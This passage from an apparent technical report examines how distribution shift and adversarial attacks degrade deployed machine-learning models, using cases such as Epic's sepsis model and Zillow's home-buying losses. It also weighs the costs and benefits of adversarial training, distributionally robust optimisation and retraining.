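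Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figures may come from differences in how the model was tested, rather than from distribution shift. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model could score well on that test by detecting sepsis that doctors had already noticed. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of US health agencies and discarded the model's scores from after a clinician had stepped in. Karandeep Singh, the study's senior author, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition.

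In studies of the model's second version, the AUROC varied with the definition of sepsis and with how predictions were counted. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, scored the model on 198,494 hospital visits under three standard definitions and got AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. A June 2026 preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, reports 0.86 if each patient counts once but 0.62 if each prediction counts separately, a larger difference than the one between Michigan's figure and Epic's.

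Differences in how sepsis is defined don't explain all of the variation in performance. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions of the model at four US health systems using the same definition, and the original's AUROC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The mix of patients is a likely reason. The new version did worse at the two specialist centres, whose patients were more complex and tended to develop sepsis later in their stay. Dutta and colleagues found a similar pattern within a single hospital system. Under the definition used to train the model, its AUROC was 0.95 among emergency patients whom staff had rated less urgent, but 0.74 among those in immediate danger. A hospital with sicker patients could therefore expect a lower AUROC from the same model because of X-shift.

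Epic released the second version in 2022. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can tune it on its own records. Wong and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, better than the original at every site. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original. Local testing is still necessary, because that threshold was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another. A hospital that copied another's threshold could easily miss far more patients than intended, or give its staff too many alerts to handle.

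All four health systems had tuned the new model, so the study can't separate the effect of tuning from the effects of the other changes. But a robust version of the original would probably not have achieved as much, because training for the worst case across many hospitals would still have taught the model to predict billing codes and doctors' reactions.

Patients and hospital staff suffered from the original model's mistakes. The Michigan study came about three years after the model's release. Replacing the model has taken even longer, and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using it in August 2025.

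### Zillow's home-buying business

Zillow, an American property website, also bought homes to renovate and resell. To make an offer, it had to forecast the home's resale price. Executives said on the Zillow Group (2021) earnings call that the plan required forecasts three to six months ahead, accurate to within about 2 percentage points.

On 2 November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it had written down its inventory of homes by about $304 million, because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose a further $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter. It closed its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff.

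Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow had bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032. The write-down was therefore about $31,000 per home bought, which is roughly 8% of the average price of the homes Zillow sold, or four times the margin of error in the plan.

One explanation is concept shift. House prices had soared during the pandemic, and when growth slowed, a home with given features no longer sold for the price past trends implied. Zillow's chief executive blamed unpredictable prices. An outside economist in Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* blamed COVID for breaking forecasters' models.

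Investors who sued Zillow blamed its managers. Their complaint, published by Kessler Topaz (2026), a law firm acting for investors, alleges that managers decided the pricing model's offers were too low for the company to meet its targets for the number of homes bought. It says they then raised the offers under a programme called Project Ketchup, and overpaid. Zillow answered that it had disclosed its pricing risks from the start, but the court refused to dismiss the case (Law360, *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*). An appeal court let the investors continue as a class (Bloomberg Law, *Zillow Investor Class Survives Appeal in Suit Over Home-Flipping*, 2025). Neither ruling settles whether the allegations are true.

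The two explanations are compatible. A model trained on calmer years could have bid too low while prices rose quickly, and managers could then have overcorrected shortly before growth slowed.

If the investors are right, a robust model would hardly have helped. A model designed to withstand a fall in prices makes lower offers, so managers in a hurry to buy would have had even more reason to override it. If the forecasts were at fault, a robust model could have reduced the losses, mainly because the company would have bought fewer homes. Sellers are more likely to accept an offer that is too high than one that is too low, so even a company whose model is right on average tends to overpay for the homes it buys.

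A limit on purchases would have given Zillow much of the same protection as a new model. Zillow learned whether a forecast was right only when it sold the home, and it was buying three homes for every one it sold, so its exposure was growing much faster than its evidence about the forecasts. Second-quarter results still looked good, but RealTrends (2021) reports that Zillow then expected its profit per home to fall by about 12 percentage points, to a loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth quarter. When Zillow paused buying in October, it cited limited capacity.

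Shareholders and about 1,600 employees bore the loss. Homeowners who had sold for too much gained, so the cost to society was smaller than the write-down. Opendoor, a rival that stayed in the business, agreed to pay $39 million to settle claims that it had misled investors about its pricing algorithm, as Bloomberg Law's *Opendoor’s $39 Million Investor Settlement Gets Final Court Nod* (2026) reports.

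### British banks in the pandemic

In August 2020, the Bank of England asked 26 banks how the Covid pandemic had affected their use of machine learning. The banks held about 88% of all UK bank assets, according to the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021). Nine of the banks, or about 35%, said that the performance of their models had suffered.

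*The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) attributes the damage to large economic changes, such as rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance, in which lenders let borrowers postpone payments. Unemployment changes the mix of borrowers, which is X-shift if the model's inputs show who has lost a job. Forbearance is closer to concept shift, because some borrowers who would once have defaulted no longer do. Bholat and colleagues add that banks also had to recalibrate their traditional models, so the problem wasn't limited to machine learning.

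Banks could report in the survey whether the effect was small or large, but not how it changed their finances. They seem to have found it bearable, since half said that machine learning and data science had become more important to their future operations and none said less important. Customers may also have suffered through loans wrongly refused or granted, but they were not surveyed. Taxpayers carried some of the risk because the government fully guaranteed one type of emergency business loan, which banks granted without checking whether the borrower was creditworthy.

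Robust training would have helped only if developers had prepared for a downturn like this one. The Bank of England doubted that anyone could have forecast it from economic data or historical predictors alone. Few developers using DRO in 2019 would have included mass unemployment and suspended mortgage payments in their training scenarios. The Bank advised monitoring and validating models more continuously.

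### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, and Google had trained a model to detect the damage in photographs about as well as specialists do. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied its use at 11 Thai clinics in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. Nurses took the photographs, often in rooms they couldn't make dark enough. In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) because their quality was too low.

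This was X-shift because the disease looked the same but the photographs were poorer than the developers had planned for. The system's fallback was to refuse poor photographs, so patients got no result instead of a wrong one. The burden fell mainly on patients who then had to travel to see a specialist. Nurses noticed the problem at once and were frustrated when the system refused photographs they thought were readable.

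The system was still much faster than the previous process, in which clinics sent photographs to specialists and waited up to ten weeks for an answer. It took minutes for the 79% of images it accepted. Training on dimmer photographs might have reduced the refusals, but darkening the room was a simpler remedy, since an eye can't be diagnosed from a photograph that doesn't show the retina.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) reports that the system also did well in a later trial in Thailand. It was 94.7% accurate at detecting disease that threatened patients' sight, compared with 93.5% for the specialists who reviewed the images.

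### How quickly do models decay?

Other models have lost little accuracy when used in new places. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled independent tests of Epic's products. The original sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.65. A model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital had an AUROC of 0.70, compared with the 0.73 that Epic had reported, though three of the five studies of this model had a significant risk of bias. The new sepsis model has also performed about as well as Epic reported so far. Epic's AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 fall within the range that Wong and colleagues measured.

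Evidence about how models perform over time is scarcer. Dutta and colleagues trained their sepsis model on hospital visits from early 2023 and tested it from March to August 2024. They calculated its performance weekly and detected no drift, although the training data were already more than nine months old when the test began. Six months without a pandemic is an easy test, but the result suggests that a model's performance need not decline quickly.

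The result is more reliable because doctors could not see the scores. If doctors can see them, an alert may prompt orders for blood cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis. Alerts can therefore make patients more likely to meet that definition, which would hide any decline in the model's performance. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their figures, though the recorded rate of sepsis at their hospitals stayed about the same after the hospitals introduced the new model.

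Training on old data can hurt a model's performance. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, kept the test data fixed and varied the gap between it and the end of the training data. Models performed better around the time of deployment when the gap was shorter. Developers often hold back their newest data to choose between versions of a model, which leaves only older data for training. Cai and Ye found that even a random split gave better accuracy than this, though less consistently. The models also tended to lose track of trends and seasonal patterns, and giving them an explicit representation of time helped. These experiments used benchmark data, so they don't measure what decay costs a business, but they suggest that developers can avoid some of the decay just by training on the most recent data.

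### How often does shift cause serious losses?

These cases don't show how common such failures are, because nobody knows how many similar models were in use without incident. They also came to light for reasons unrelated to how often models fail. Zillow had to report its losses because its shares trade publicly, and Waymo's 2026 driverless-car recalls are on record because carmakers must report safety defects. Michigan's hospital had researchers who could test a supplier's claims. A lender whose model starts rejecting good applicants may never find out, because the applicants it rejects never get the chance to repay a loan.

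Academic benchmarks are no more representative. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, measured how much accuracy standard models lost in 15 tasks when applied to, for example, new regions or types of patient. The median loss was 5.1 percentage points. Accuracy fell by only 1.3 points when predicting people's incomes in a new region, but by 22.6 when predicting whether homeowners in a different risk category would repay a credit line. Gardner and colleagues chose tasks in which accuracy changed, so the median doesn't show how much accuracy a typical application would lose. The losses tended to be larger where the proportion of positive labels had changed more, which an operator can check as labels come in.

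The break-even condition depends on p, the share of inputs that are exposed, and even the Bank of England's survey doesn't measure it. The survey counts banks, and a bank would have reported a negative effect whether one of its models had deteriorated or all of them had. The published cases are better evidence about how much an error can cost and how long it can go unnoticed.

An operator can use its own records to estimate how often natural shift occurs. This is much easier than estimating how often attacks occur, because shift tends to affect many inputs at once and nobody is trying to hide the errors. If a bank's error rate had risen from 5% to 8%, a random sample of 1,000 recent payments with reliable labels would reveal the increase about 98% of the time. Ruling out a worrying rate of evasion attacks took a sample of about 20,000.

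## What does robust training cost, and what does it achieve?

Once a bank has estimated how often attacks and shifts affect its payments, it still needs to know how much a robust model would help. Experiments show fairly clearly that adversarial training, the main defence against attacks, makes them much less likely to succeed, but multiplies computing costs and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Results for DRO, the best-known method for natural shift, are more disappointing, and simpler methods often do better.

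### Adversarial training, step by step

In ordinary training, the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to lower its loss, a score that grows as predictions get further from the correct labels. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst version of each example that an attacker could produce. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, write the objective in a form equivalent to this:

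minimise over θ the sum, over all training examples, of max loss(f(x + δ), y), where no entry of δ exceeds ε

Here f is the model, θ stands for its parameters, and δ is the attacker's change to the input x. The limit ε applies separately to the change in each input value, such as the brightness of one pixel.

Nobody can find the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it in small steps:

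1. Run a batch of training examples through the model, then work backwards to find how the loss would respond to a small change in each input value.
2. Move every value slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and trim any change that exceeds ε.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until the attack has taken K steps.
4. Run the altered examples through the model once more, work backwards again, and adjust the parameters to lower the loss on them.

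Ordinary training consists of step 4 alone, on unaltered examples. Each attack step needs a forward and backward pass through the model, so adversarial training needs K + 1 passes for every one in ordinary training. With ten attack steps, a common choice, it takes about 11 times as much computation. The true multiple can be up to a third lower, because attack steps don't require computing how the loss depends on the parameters.

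Raff and colleagues put the increase in computing at 100 to more than 1,000 times. Attack steps alone can't explain this, since a developer would need 99 per update to reach 100 times the ordinary amount, and 999 to reach 1,000 times. The figure makes more sense if it includes the larger datasets and networks used in the strongest defences. Suppose a standard model trains 200 times on each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs, or 10 million examples in total. A robust model that trains once on each of 300 million artificial images, with ten attack steps per image, needs 30 × 11 = 330 times as much computing. If its network also takes four times as much computing to run, the multiple is 1,320.

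A developer who applies adversarial training to an existing model and dataset can therefore expect a roughly tenfold increase in computing. Whether that matters depends on how much training costs now. If the bank spends $50 on computing each time it trains its fraud model, 11 times as much is $550, which is trivial beside the salaries in a $500,000 project. If robust training took 1,000 times as much computing, each run would cost $50,000, and a bank that retrains every month would spend $600,000 a year.

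### Does more expensive hardware help?

In *Survival of the Cheapest*, Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024) rented three kinds of Nvidia chip and measured how long an attack on an image classifier ran on each before it caused an error. Attacks took about 20% longer to cause an error on the cheapest chip, the L4, than on the V100, a data-centre chip that researchers often use. Meyers and colleagues put the saving from using the L4 instead of the V100 at 75%, although the hourly prices they list, $0.81 and $2.55, imply 68%.

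The 20% is weak evidence that the cheaper chip makes models safer. The experiments tested one network design against one simple attack, with 100 attacked images per trial, and did not include adversarial training. On the L4, Meyers and colleagues also tried a defence that reduces the precision of the images, which may account for some of the difference. Under attack, accuracy fell to about the level of random guessing on all three chips, so the models that lasted longer were still easy to defeat.

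The result does suggest that a developer shouldn't pay for a faster chip to gain robustness. Survival time depended about as strongly on the model's prediction time as on the size of the attacker's changes, and training time made no difference. A slow model delays an attacker who has to query it repeatedly, but it also delays every customer. In *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)*, Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024) similarly found that deeper networks survived slightly longer than shallow ones, mainly because they were slower, but that their training costs rose far more than their survival times.

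Both papers use the ratio of training time per example to expected survival time to test whether a model is worth defending. If the ratio is greater than one, attackers can break the model in less time than its owner can train it. This is a useful warning for images, where an attack requires little besides computing. It fits card fraud less well, since a thief's main expense is the stolen cards.

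### What the best robust models achieve

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended image classifiers by their accuracy under attack. In its main CIFAR-10 ranking, the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, a change people barely notice. As of April 2026, the top model classified 93.68% of unaltered photographs correctly and 73.71% of attacked ones. An undefended model typically gets almost none of the attacked photographs right.

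That is a large improvement, but an attacker who can make several attempts will probably still get through. If each attacked photograph has a 26% chance of fooling the model, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten photographs has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The defence is more useful where each attempt is expensive or where the operator blocks attackers after one or two failures.

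Scaling up has brought modest gains. The security researcher Carlini reproduced an earlier copy of the table, in which a leading model has 93.27% standard accuracy and 71.07% robust accuracy. Its developers trained it on 50 million artificial images. The 2026 leader is a deeper network trained on 300 million, and its robust accuracy is 2.6 points higher and its standard accuracy 0.4 points higher. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of object instead of ten, the best model on RobustBench is 75.22% accurate on unaltered images but only 42.66% on attacked ones.

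Even these figures depend on the attacks used to measure them. The second-ranked CIFAR-10 model was 75.28% accurate against the leaderboard's standard attacks, which would have put it first, but a different attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10%. A bank that estimates s₁, the robust model's error rate on attacked inputs, from its own tests should likewise expect a determined attacker to push that rate somewhat higher.

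The accuracy penalty z was 7.9 points in the results that Samsinger and colleagues used. It has since shrunk, but by how much depends on the comparison. The 2026 leader scores only 1.5 points below the same standard model, which reaches 95.2%. But the leader's developers had far more data and computing, and a standard model trained with similar resources can reach about 99%, which would make the penalty 5.3 points.

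The difference also changes the break-even calculation. If all errors are equally harmful and every attack on the standard model succeeds, the 2026 leader is a better choice than the 95.2% model when attackers alter more than about 2% of images, and a better choice than a 99% model when they alter more than about 6.7%. Both thresholds are well below the earlier 17%, but still above the 1% that Samsinger and colleagues thought realistic.

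### Protecting only against the errors that matter

Average robust accuracy can hide large differences between classes. Zhang and Evans trained a small network to read handwritten digits and checked, for each test image, whether they could prove that no permitted change to the pixels would alter the network's answer. The share of images without such a proof, which they call the robust error, was 13.8% overall, but 3.67% for zeros and 22.28% for eights. In a similar test on CIFAR-10 with smaller permitted changes, the robust error was 35.6% for trucks and 57.2% for dogs.

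These are upper limits on how often attacks could succeed, because an image may be safe even if nobody can prove it. They still show that the average can mislead an operator who cares mostly about one class. For example, being hard to fool about trees does not make up for a car's model misreading a stop sign. The operator should measure both s₁ and z for the class where errors are dangerous, since the loss of ordinary accuracy may also be uneven across classes.

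Robust training normally treats every mistake as equally bad, so it uses much of the network's capacity to prevent mistakes that no attacker would profit from. Zhang and Evans proposed cost-sensitive robustness as a remedy. The developer fills in a table whose entry in row j and column k is the harm done if an attacker makes the model read an input of class j as class k. The entry is zero if the mistake is harmless. The training objective adds the ordinary loss on unaltered examples to a penalty for each attack that might succeed, weighted by its entry in the table. A setting α controls the overall weight of the penalties.

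The table compares this method with general robust training on the handwritten digits.

| Mistakes that training guards against | Robust error, general training | Robust error, cost-sensitive training | Ordinary error, general training | Ordinary error, cost-sensitive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fours read as nines | 10.08% | 1.02% | 3.39% | 3.00% |
| Eights read as any other digit | 22.28% | 5.75% | 3.39% | 3.37% |
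| Any other digit read as a one | 2.23% | 0.14% | 3.39% | 3.29% |
| Even digits read as any other digit | 13.13% | 9.44% | 3.39% | 2.82% |

Concentrating on a few kinds of mistake cut the robust error by between about three-quarters and nine-tenths without reducing ordinary accuracy. Protecting all the even digits, which covers half of the possible mistakes, cut it by only 28%. Training can also assign different costs to different mistakes. Zhang and Evans imagined a cheque forger who wants to turn small digits into large ones, and set the cost of each mistake at the square of the difference between the two digits, so that reading a 1 as a 9 costs 64 times as much as reading it as a 2. The average cost of potential attacks fell by 58%, while ordinary error rose only from 3.39% to 3.47%.

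The idea suits fraud detection, because thieves want the model to classify fraud as genuine and have little reason to want the reverse. The gains might be smaller, though. A fraud model has only two classes, so making it harder for fraud to pass will tend to get more genuine payments flagged as fraud. The experiments also used small networks, and Zhang and Evans say that proofs of this kind were feasible only for toy models and simple attacks. After general robust training on CIFAR-10, their network misclassified about 31.8% of unaltered photographs, an error rate few businesses would accept.

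### Using what attackers can afford

Developers can also account for the attacker's costs in robust training. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) did this in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* for a model that detects malicious links in Twitter spam. Spammers can buy a new domain name more cheaply than they can rent a new server, and some features are easier to raise than to lower. A single limit ε for all features doesn't reflect these differences, so training with it protects the model against changes that no spammer could afford and leaves it vulnerable to cheap ones.

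Chen and colleagues trained a model that combines many decision trees, as fraud detectors often do. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether a link redirects more than three times. The researchers first set how far an attacker could plausibly raise or lower each feature. For each possible test, some examples lie close enough to the threshold for an attacker to push them across it. The training algorithm puts these examples on whichever side makes the test least useful, then picks the test that works best under that worst case.

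Ordinary adversarial training would have been impractical here. The strongest known attack on such models can take an hour to alter one example. At that rate, attacking a million training examples once would take a single machine about 114 years. Faster attacks exist, but Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which training against one of them made a model weaker against other kinds.

The best of the 19 robust models that Chen and colleagues trained was 10.6 times as hard to evade as a standard one, on a scale based on how hard each feature is to change. A spammer wouldn't necessarily have to spend 10.6 times as much money to evade it. Chen and colleagues' method also gave better accuracy and fewer false alarms than robust training with a single limit for all features. Allowing for larger changes generally lowered accuracy and didn't always add protection, so a developer has to try several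 settings.

This is more encouraging for the bank than the image results. Its staff already know which features a thief can change cheaply and can build that knowledge into the training. Making evasion more expensive may also deter some thieves.

### Training for the worst case over distributions

Adversarial training assumes that someone moves each input a short distance. Natural shift changes the whole population of inputs, so DRO applies the same worst-case idea to distributions. Ordinary training minimises the expected loss under the training distribution P. DRO instead solves

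minimise over θ the maximum, over every distribution Q in a set 𝒬, of the expected loss under Q

The set 𝒬 usually contains every distribution within some distance r of the training data. The developer chooses r and the measure of distance, and the result depends heavily on these choices.

Suppose 80% of the bank's training payments were in shops and 20% online. Model A is wrong on 2% of shop payments and 6% of online ones, while model B is wrong on 3% and 4%. On the training mix, A has the lower error rate, 2.8% against 3.2%.

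If the bank allows for an online share of up to 30%, the worst-case error rates are 3.2% for A and 3.3% for B, so DRO picks A. This range is too narrow if the online share later reaches 80%, because A will then err on 5.2% of payments and B on only 3.8%. If the bank allows for any mix, the worst-case error rates are 6% for A and 4% for B, so DRO picks B. That choice is too cautious if the mix never changes, since the bank gives up 0.4 points of accuracy without any benefit.

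If 𝒬 is larger still and lets the relation between payments and fraud change without limit, any rule the model learns could be exactly wrong. No model can then beat a coin toss in the worst case, so the objective no longer separates good models from bad ones.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, give a formula for this trade-off. They measure the distance between two distributions by how much of the data one would have to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. For a standard model, the additional loss after a shift is at most

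L × (distance from the training distribution to the new one) + a remainder

where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can grow with distance. For DRO, the limit is

L × (distance from the nearest distribution in 𝒬 to the new one) + a penalty for caution + a remainder

A larger r raises the penalty for caution. It also reduces the first term, but only until 𝒬 contains the new distribution, when that term reaches zero. These are upper limits, so they show how DRO can beat standard training but don't guarantee that it will. To choose r well, the developer must know roughly how large the shift will be. Li and colleagues note that reliable learning under arbitrary shifts is generally impossible without information beyond the training data.

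In practice, developers rarely have that information. Namkoong says in *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts* that they tend to choose the set for mathematical convenience. For one DRO model trained on Californian census records, the worst-case distribution did not resemble the data from any real state. Other models trained on such a worst case did better in the worst of 50 states, but their overall accuracy dropped a lot.

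### How robust methods perform on real tables

Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods on TableShift, their benchmark of 15 prediction tasks. Some were standard methods, including boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees in sequence. Others were methods for handling a change in the share of positive labels, methods that look for patterns shared by several sets of training data, and versions of DRO.

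No robust method consistently beat the standard methods. Some robust methods narrowed the gap between accuracy before and after the shift, but they were less accurate before it. Changes in the share of positive labels were still linked to a loss of accuracy, even with methods designed for such changes.

Accuracy before a shift was the best predictor of accuracy after it, with a correlation of 0.81 across tasks and methods. Accuracy before the shift and the change in the share of positive labels together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy after it. But Gardner and colleagues pooled all 15 tasks, so some of the correlation may only reflect that easy tasks are easy both before and after a shift. A bank choosing between models for one task needs to know whether the pattern holds within that task before it can pick the most accurate model and ignore robustness.

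Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, found that a model's accuracy on the data it was developed on often doesn't predict its accuracy on new data. They trained models on one place or period and tested them on another, mainly using US census and traffic records. Among models trained in California to predict who earned over $50,000 and then tested in Puerto Rico, accuracy in California explained only 19% of the variation in accuracy in Puerto Rico. For an artificial X-shift from younger to older Californians, the figure was 84%. The most accurate model on the old data is therefore a reasonable choice under X-shift but can be a poor one under concept shift.

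In the original study, 169 moves lowered accuracy by more than 8 points, and concept shift accounted for over half of the fall in 87% of them. A 2025 revision extends the comparison to eight datasets, 172 pairs of distributions and 45 methods. Concept shift is still the most common kind of shift, and robust methods still do no better than standard ones. The type of model and the care taken in tuning it matter more than the choice of 𝒬.

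Liu and colleagues think that missing information explains why concept shift is so common in tabular data. A photograph of a dog contains nearly everything a person needs to label it, so the relation between picture and label is much the same everywhere. A census record leaves out many things that affect income, such as local politics and the state of the economy. If these differ between two places, people with identical records will have different incomes. A model that predicts income from these records therefore cannot be accurate in both places, even with worst-case training.

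DRO also trains for a worst case chosen without any information about where the model will be used. In the original study, DRO did well in three of seven featured settings but poorly in the rest, and its results varied greatly with its configuration. It improved markedly when Liu and colleagues chose the configuration using data from the new place. They had also built the DRO models on neural networks, which tend to do worse than boosted trees on tabular data, so the networks may explain some of DRO's poor results. Boosted trees lost about as much accuracy as other models when moved to a new place, but ended up ahead because they were more accurate to begin with.

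Earlier work was more hopeful, perhaps partly because of how it tested methods. Liu and colleagues examined several popular benchmarks in which researchers train a model on one demographic group and test it on another. A model trained on the first group did nearly as well on the second group as one trained on the second group, so the relation between inputs and answers hardly differed between them. A method that succeeds on such a benchmark may never have been tested on a serious concept shift.

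Concept shift may not dominate everywhere. Most of the moves were between places, and the one featured move between periods, from 2010 to 2017 in New York, was mainly X-shift. A bank whose customers change gradually might see more X-shift than these studies suggest, though fraudsters who change their methods would add concept shift.

### Where robust methods and pretraining do help

Robust methods do better when developers can describe the likely shift in a few words. Namkoong's example is an autocomplete service used by several demographic groups. Ordinary training favours the majority, so minority users get worse suggestions and some leave. The next round of training data then contains even fewer examples from them. DRO can break this cycle by keeping performance more even between groups.

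The simplest version uses predefined groups. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues trained networks to minimise the highest loss among these groups. This is the same as DRO over every possible mix of the groups, because the worst mix consists entirely of the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues stress that the method needs strong regularisation, which stops a model from fitting its training examples too closely. Without it, a large network can reach almost zero training loss in every group, which leaves the method little to improve, and still fail on new examples from the smaller groups.

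Knowing the direction of a shift also helps. Li and colleagues studied a company that orders stock before it knows the demand, and expects demand to rise by an uncertain amount. With a robust plan, the company orders more in advance and spends less on emergency supplies later. In robust satisficing, an alternative to DRO, the planner chooses an acceptable average cost, and the method limits how quickly costs can exceed it as demand departs from past data. Robust satisficing cost less than DRO when early orders were cheap and demand rose much more than the planner had assumed. DRO is the better choice when the planner knows the size of a shift but not its direction.

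Another option is to use an ensemble, which pools the predictions of several models. Cai and Ye cite 2025 work by Gorishniy and colleagues in which ensembles coped well with distribution shifts in tabular data. The operator doesn't need to choose a set of distributions, but must train and run more models.

Broader pretraining has worked well for images, where Namkoong says the main limit is now the cost of collecting data. Tables are harder because no one can gather comparable records from the whole internet. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to use a language model's knowledge instead. They turned each census record into sentences that gave the value of each feature, then used the language model to convert the text into 4,096 numbers. A small neural network made the prediction from those numbers.

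One test compared the new approach with other methods on 7,650 transfers from one US state to another. Excluding cases where the top two methods were within a point of each other, the new approach was the best in 85% of transfers when predicting income and 78% when predicting whether people had changed address. For public health insurance, it was the best in only 45%.

Further training on 32 labelled records from the new state raised these shares to 86%, 86% and 56%. On the insurance task, the average gain was 1.2 points over all moves, but 5.4 points over the 500 moves with the worst concept shift. Labelling so few records costs unusually little, but even the version without further training relied on 32 labelled records for choosing its settings, so an operator with no labels from the new place might do worse.

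### Which remedy suits which shift?

Reweighting is the remedy for X-shift that takes the least work, provided that the old data contain enough of the inputs that have become common. Each training example gets a weight equal to the current share of its type of input divided by that type's share in the training data. If online payments have risen from 20% to 80% of all payments, each old online payment gets a weight of 4 and each old shop payment a weight of 0.25. The bank needs only a record of recent inputs, without new labels.

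But the reweighted data are worth less than they appear. Statisticians estimate their effective size as

(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

With this change in the mix, 10,000 old payments have an effective size of about 3,100. If only 1% of the old payments had been online, the effective size would be about 160, and the model would learn almost everything about online fraud from a hundred examples. In that case, the bank should collect and label more online payments.

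If the overall share of fraud has risen but nothing else has changed, the bank can correct the model's probabilities by raising every payment's odds of fraud in proportion to the increase. This fails if the fraudsters have also changed their methods.

Handling concept shift requires new information, and looking for a missing feature is the best place to start. Liu and colleagues did this after finding that accuracy fell by 10.3 points from California to Puerto Rico. They trained one model on each place's data, compared the two models' predictions for kinds of people found in both places, and used a small decision tree to describe where the predictions differed most. The differences were concentrated among college-educated people in fields such as management, business and education. Because these jobs depend on communication and most people in Puerto Rico speak mainly Spanish, the researchers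 added a feature for English proficiency, which reduced the fall in accuracy to 2.1 points.

The same feature made no significant difference in South Dakota. A useful feature has to measure what differs between the two places, and finding it takes someone who knows them. The bank must also have the feature for both old and new payments. If fraud shifted towards gift cards, the bank might add how recently the cardholder's account details changed, if it had kept those records.

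When no such feature exists, the bank needs labels from the new conditions, and it can choose which payments to label. Liu and colleagues compared 250 new records drawn at random from Puerto Rico with 250 drawn from the group where the two models disagreed. The records from the disagreement group improved accuracy more for all five types of model they tried. If the bank can get only a few dozen labels, a pretrained model may work better, but the bank should hold some labels back to check that it does.

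All of these remedies need some data from the new conditions. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2026), a commentary on business forecasting, points out that such data are often unavailable, as when a company is about to enter a new market, start an unfamiliar kind of advertising campaign or face the aftermath of a natural disaster. Worst-group training is most useful in these cases, if the company can name the groups whose shares might change and has enough examples of each. For example, a bank expanding abroad could train for the existing country where its model performs worst. The model would then be better prepared for a different mix of familiar customers, but the bank would have no assurance that it would work in a country where payment and fraud patterns are unlike any in its records.

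## When is it cheaper to retrain, restrict or fall back?

An operator has cheaper ways to limit the losses that a robust model would reduce. They can retrain the existing model, stop using it where it does badly, or pass difficult cases to a person. These measures reduce either the number of exposed inputs that reach the model or its error rate on them, so a robust model would save less.

Even a small improvement from retraining can mean that a robust model is not worth having. In the earlier example of natural shift, the robust model cut the error rate on shifted payments from 8% to 5%, for a net saving of only 0.125 cents per payment. If retraining alone cut that error rate from 8% to 7%, the robust model would save 0.75 cents less and would no longer be worthwhile. The bank should therefore compare a robust model with a well-maintained standard one.

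### What a retraining has to earn

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat retraining as a planning problem over T periods, such as the months of a year. In each period, the operator either keeps the current model or trains a new one on the latest data. If N is the number of predictions per period, c the cost of an error and R the cost of one retraining, the total cost is

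c·N × (sum of the error rates in all periods) + R × (number of retrainings)

R includes much more than computing. Staff also have to collect and clean the data, check the new model and deploy it, and the new model may have faults that the old one didn't.

The ratio α = R/(c·N) is the total reduction in error rate, summed over months, that a retraining must achieve to pay for itself. If α is 0.1, for example, the new model must lower the error rate by 10 percentage points for one month or by 1 point for ten months.

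The other important quantity is L, the most that one period's newer data can change the error rate. Regol and colleagues show that the cheapest schedule has at most

T − √(α/L)

retrainings. Suppose that a company makes 100,000 predictions a month, each error costs $2 and retraining costs $20,000, so that α is 20,000 ÷ 200,000 = 0.1. If a month's newer data can change the error rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, L is 0.001 and √(α/L) is 10. Over 12 months, the bound allows two retrainings.

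No retraining would save as much as it costs. A model trained in month 6 is six months newer than the original, so it lowers the error rate by at most 0.6 points. Over the seven months from month 6 to month 12, it prevents at most 4,200 errors, which saves $8,400. Retraining in month 7 could save the same amount, and retraining in any other month would save less. Even retraining every month would save at most $15,600 over the year, less than the price of a single retraining.

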